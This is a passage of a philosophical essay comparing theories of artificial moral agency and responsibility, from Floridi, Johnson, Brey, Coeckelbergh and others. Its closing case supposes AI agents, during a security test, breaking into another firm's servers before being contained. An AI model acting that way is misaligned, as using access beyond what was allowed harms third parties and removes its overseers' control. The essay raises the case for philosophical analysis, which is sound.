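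However, much of Floridi's list describes harms to which many people contributed a little, rather than harms that were nobody's fault. If eleven people each skipped a check, naming the program as the source does not explain why they skipped them. Floridi can still ask why, because he separates accountability from responsibility and gives the creators of artificial agents a demanding duty of stewardship. But he also sees an advantage in freeing the development of such agents from the limits of the traditional view, which is what worries his critics.

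The other gain Floridi claims is that people can deal directly with the agent that did the harm. He bases his scale of censure for programs on the one for people, so monitoring and modification correspond to mild disapproval, isolation to prison, and deletion to execution. He suggests that societies may need agencies to police artificial agents, much as they came to need police and courts when human dealings grew more complex and less direct. He also considers a list of agents that comply with a code of ethics, from which the authorities could remove offenders.

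All three forms of censure are sensible ways to deal with harmful software, but engineers can isolate or delete a program without believing it is a moral agent, just as they would a corrupted spreadsheet. The comparison with people is least convincing for deletion, the severest penalty. An execution removes a particular person, whereas a company that deletes one copy of a program may still be running ten thousand identical ones. Someone has to decide whether the offender is the copy, the version or the whole product line, and the sensible answer depends on which of them is likely to cause the harm again.

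### Harm from harmless acts

Floridi also wants to explain what he calls "distributed morality", in which many small interactions between agents have a large moral effect that none of them would have had alone. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver down Mill Lane to avoid a traffic jam. This saves her four minutes and harms nobody. But if the app sends 600 drivers the same way within an hour, an ambulance gets stuck behind them and the patient dies. None of the drivers did anything wrong, and each of the app's recommendations would have been harmless by itself. Small acts can also add up to something good, as when a million shoppers each give a few pence to a relief fund.

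If we judge one person's action at a time, we could miss the harm on Mill Lane. Floridi's method can include it, because an observer can choose total traffic as an observable and set a limit on it. It doesn't matter that the traffic has no goal, since Floridi left goals out of his conditions for agency with such cases in mind.

But we can explain what went wrong without a new kind of moral agent. The app's designers could have kept track of the total, since their system made all 600 recommendations. The case would be harder if the drivers had used a dozen rival apps, because no company could then have seen how much traffic it was helping to create. The stream of cars might then count as an agent at some level of abstraction, and as an evil one by Floridi's definition. Whether or not it did, the council would close the lane to through traffic.

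Unlike a stream of cars, the housing association also has a board that can be told when its decisions conflict, and a procedure for revising them. Floridi's term covers both organised groups and crowds, but the reasons for treating an association as a moral agent don't extend to a crowd.

### A landmine and a worm

Deborah Johnson worries about what people stop noticing once they call a computer a moral agent. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argues that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. On the traditional account, as she describes it, an agent's mental states cause an outward action, which affects someone who can be helped or harmed. She grants that a computer can meet every condition except having the mental states, which must include an intention to act. She locates freedom in this intention. For example, John and Jack may have the same beliefs and desires about Mary,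 and each may have a gun within reach, but only John forms the intention to shoot her.

Johnson still distinguishes computers from rocks and rivers. People design a computer system to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and it stays directed at those tasks after their work is finished. She calls this directedness "intentionality". Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. The intentions of the designer and the soldiers who laid the mine explain why it was in the field and why it exploded, even though none of them meant to kill that child. Johnson describes the designer, the artefact and the user as a triad that acts together, and she wants moral evaluation to cover all three.

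Johnson says the same about a program that looks for vulnerable computers on the internet, infects them with a worm, and learns which methods work best. After a while neither its designer nor its user may know exactly how it does this. She thinks their ignorance makes no difference to the triad and means only that they took a risk by releasing something whose effects they couldn't foresee.

Unlike Floridi's conditions, Johnson's account distinguishes things people made from natural ones. A river that cuts a new bed can look rather like a program that learns, if an observer considers only whether each is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Johnson can point out that nobody designed the river, whereas people made the program and could have made it differently, so it is reasonable to ask whether they should have.

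Johnson's case against machine agency is weaker. She says that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability is like human freedom, yet she concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents. If nobody can know, she can conclude only that nobody has shown that they are. She also says that the worm program "learns as it was programmed to learn", but parents and evolution shape how a child learns, and the child still becomes an agent in her own right. Johnson would presumably reply that the child is free, but her argument would then depend on the kind of freedom that she calls mysterious.

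Johnson's practical warning, which doesn't depend on freedom, is that treating computers as independent agents separates what they do from what their makers and users do. Technology then seems to develop by a logic of its own, and people become less likely to intervene or demand better designs. She continued the argument with Keith Miller in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (Johnson and Miller, 2008), which objects to detaching computer systems from the people who design them and the social conditions in which people use them.

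This is a prediction about how people will react. Experimenters have found that people will blame machines, but to test the prediction they would need to find out whether people who blame a machine blame its makers less. Experience with companies suggests that the danger is real but avoidable. A bank may pay a large fine and keep the managers whose decisions led to it, so that the shareholders bear the cost. But courts can convict both a company and one of its directors, so judging an organisation doesn't have to protect the individuals in it. Blaming a program alone would be worse than blaming a bank alone, because the program has no money to compensate anyone.

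### A moral role without agency

Johnson and Miller also criticise Floridi's use of levels of abstraction, as Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) summarise in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*. If something can be a moral agent at one level and not at another, moral agency becomes relative to how the thing is described. Johnson and Miller hold that morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and standards, so Floridi begs the question if he widens the class of moral agents by changing the level.

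Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that Floridi moves from claiming that something counts as an agent at a certain level to claiming that it really is one. They point out that describing a driverless car as a decision-maker doesn't turn it into a conscious being with a mind. Floridi could deny that he makes this move, since he thinks nothing is an agent except at some level. But then, if a critic insisted on a level that includes mental states, he couldn't say she was wrong about what the car is, only that her level was less useful for his purposes.

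Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri prefer to say that artificial systems have a moral role without moral agency. A car that prompts its driver to fasten her seat belt improves her conduct, and an algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination from lending benefits applicants. Neither system acts in the strict sense, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions that explain what the agent does. They argue that Floridi's conditions describe behaviour without distinguishing it from action.

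The distinction between a role and agency is easy to apply to a seat-belt alarm but harder to apply to the housing association. If acting requires a mind, and the association has no mind besides its members' minds, it can't do wrong, even if its boilers are dangerous. List and Pettit would say that the association has beliefs and aims, because it has states that guide its decisions as beliefs and aims guide a person's. Anyone who accepts that answer for associations needs some other reason to reject it for software. Borrowed understanding could be that reason, since the association has members who know what its decisions mean and software has no such members.

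### Factors instead of agents

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, offers a more detailed vocabulary for moral roles. He judges concepts by their usefulness, meaning whether they draw attention to something important without hiding something else that matters. By this test he finds both merit and harm in calling artefacts moral agents. In his account of an earlier paper by Johnson and Thomas Powers, even a speed bump is a moral agent, because its designers meant it to slow cars and it enforces a moral rule. Calling it a moral agent draws attention to how much speed bumps affect people's conduct, but hides the fact that people can reason with a driver, whereas they can only build, alter or remove a speed bump.

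Brey therefore prefers to speak of moral factors, the parts of a network that affect moral conduct or outcomes. They can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is a positive, intentional factor in safe driving. A pothole that makes drivers slow down is a positive but accidental one, and oil poured on the road to cause a crash is a negative, intentional one. A police officer directing traffic is a factor too, but she is also a moral agent, who can deliberate and bear responsibility.

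Brey's "structural ethics" studies how such factors work together and how to rearrange them. To find out whether a network of security cameras protects people's privacy, for example, an investigator would look at the software, the operators' conduct, the rules they follow, and who can enter the room where the pictures are displayed. This approach suits Mill Lane. The app, the drivers, the width of the road and the council's signs all contributed to the patient's death, and the council can consider changing any of them without first deciding which are agents.

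Brey's term "moral factor" covers so much that it can miss what Floridi wanted to pick out. A pothole and a mail filter that learns are both moral factors, but an engineer who inspects them can roughly predict next week's behaviour only for the pothole. Brey could easily add a category for factors that adapt. Organisations are harder for him to accommodate. He treats them as parts of networks, and says that when artefacts contribute to an outcome, only human beings bear responsibility for it. Suppose the housing association orders a faulty boiler that all three board members voted against. If the association can be responsible for the order, as List and Pettit think, it has no obvious place in Brey's division between responsible humans and other factors.

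### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that Floridi and the philosophers he criticises all wrongly assume that people can find out what an agent is really like, whether they describe it in terms of mental states or system states. Coeckelbergh says that in ordinary life people go by how others appear to them, and he proposes that they do the same with machines. If a robot appears to act freely and to know what it is doing, people may ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to it, whatever is going on inside.

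Coeckelbergh doesn't think all such ascriptions are equally good. A court that carefully reconstructs a crime, imagining the positions of the criminal and the victim, does better than one that relies on a first impression, although both can judge only by appearances. Any punishment would also be virtual. A designer could build a robot that looked unhappy when blamed, which might satisfy people's desire for revenge without hurting anybody. Coeckelbergh isn't enthusiastic about this because he suspects it would make society less humane. He also thought in 2009 that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent, and that people should blame designers and users for harm unless they could show they weren't responsible.

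Relying on appearance is a problem because designers control it. A company could give an unreliable product a sorrowful voice, and customers would have some justification for blaming the product. A lending program that only printed "refused" would receive no virtual blame, even if it had ruined more people. Chatbots now apologise fluently, so the appearance Coeckelbergh considered a remote prospect has become much easier to produce. This makes his proposal more relevant than it was in 2009, but also gives companies more opportunity to exploit it.

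His approach doesn't fit organisations very well either. An insurance company has no face or voice, and people who blame it usually rely on its records and decisions, rather than its friendly advertisements, to find out what it knew and when. They could investigate a machine the same way, by asking how it works and who had been warned about it. This would give them more than appearances to go on, even if they never learned whether the machine had a mind.

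### Which practices should include machines?

In 2020 Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed setting aside the question of what moral agency requires. They thought the debate between traditional and functional definitions had become conceptually confused and had little practical effect. They wanted philosophers to ask instead how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume the participants are responsible moral agents.

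The answer can vary from one practice to another. The housing association can sign a contract, defend itself in court and apologise to its tenants. An accident inquiry might examine a mail filter's decisions as closely as a clerk's, but an apology from the filter would not resolve anything. A hospital might let a diagnostic program contribute to a discussion of a patient's treatment but still require a doctor to sign the decision and explain it to the family.

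The older questions remain. To decide whether a machine should be able to apologise for a company, people have to know what an apology is for. If an apology has to come from someone who understands the complaint, they also need to know whether the machine understands it. But they can take these questions one at a time, and a mistake about one practice need not lead to mistakes about others. Allowing a program's records as evidence, for instance, doesn't commit anyone to letting the program take the blame.

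### One break-in, several vocabularies

The vocabularies are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose an AI company is testing its software agents' skill in computer security, and the agents break into another firm's servers. The company names its agents as the source, its engineers study the agents' records to find out why they did it, and the agents are moved to an isolated network. A parliamentary committee then asks the company, not the agents, to answer for the damage. Floridi could call the agents accountable for the break-in and regard their containment as censure by isolation. Johnson would insist that they acted together with the people who built them and set up the test, so containing them dealt with only one part of the triad. For Brey, the agents, the test and the safeguards would all be moral factors, and responsibility would lie with the people behind them. Aboumohammadi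 Ardakan and Zakeri would say that the agents had played a moral role without acting in the strict sense. Coeckelbergh would ask how the agents appeared to those who dealt with them, and might allow some virtual blame if they seemed to know what they were doing. Behdadi and Munthe could note that the agents have a place in the engineers' inquiry, which examines what the agents did, but not in the committee's, which seeks answers from the company. List and Pettit would add that the company might owe those answers as an organisation, even if no single employee had made the decision that led to the break-in.
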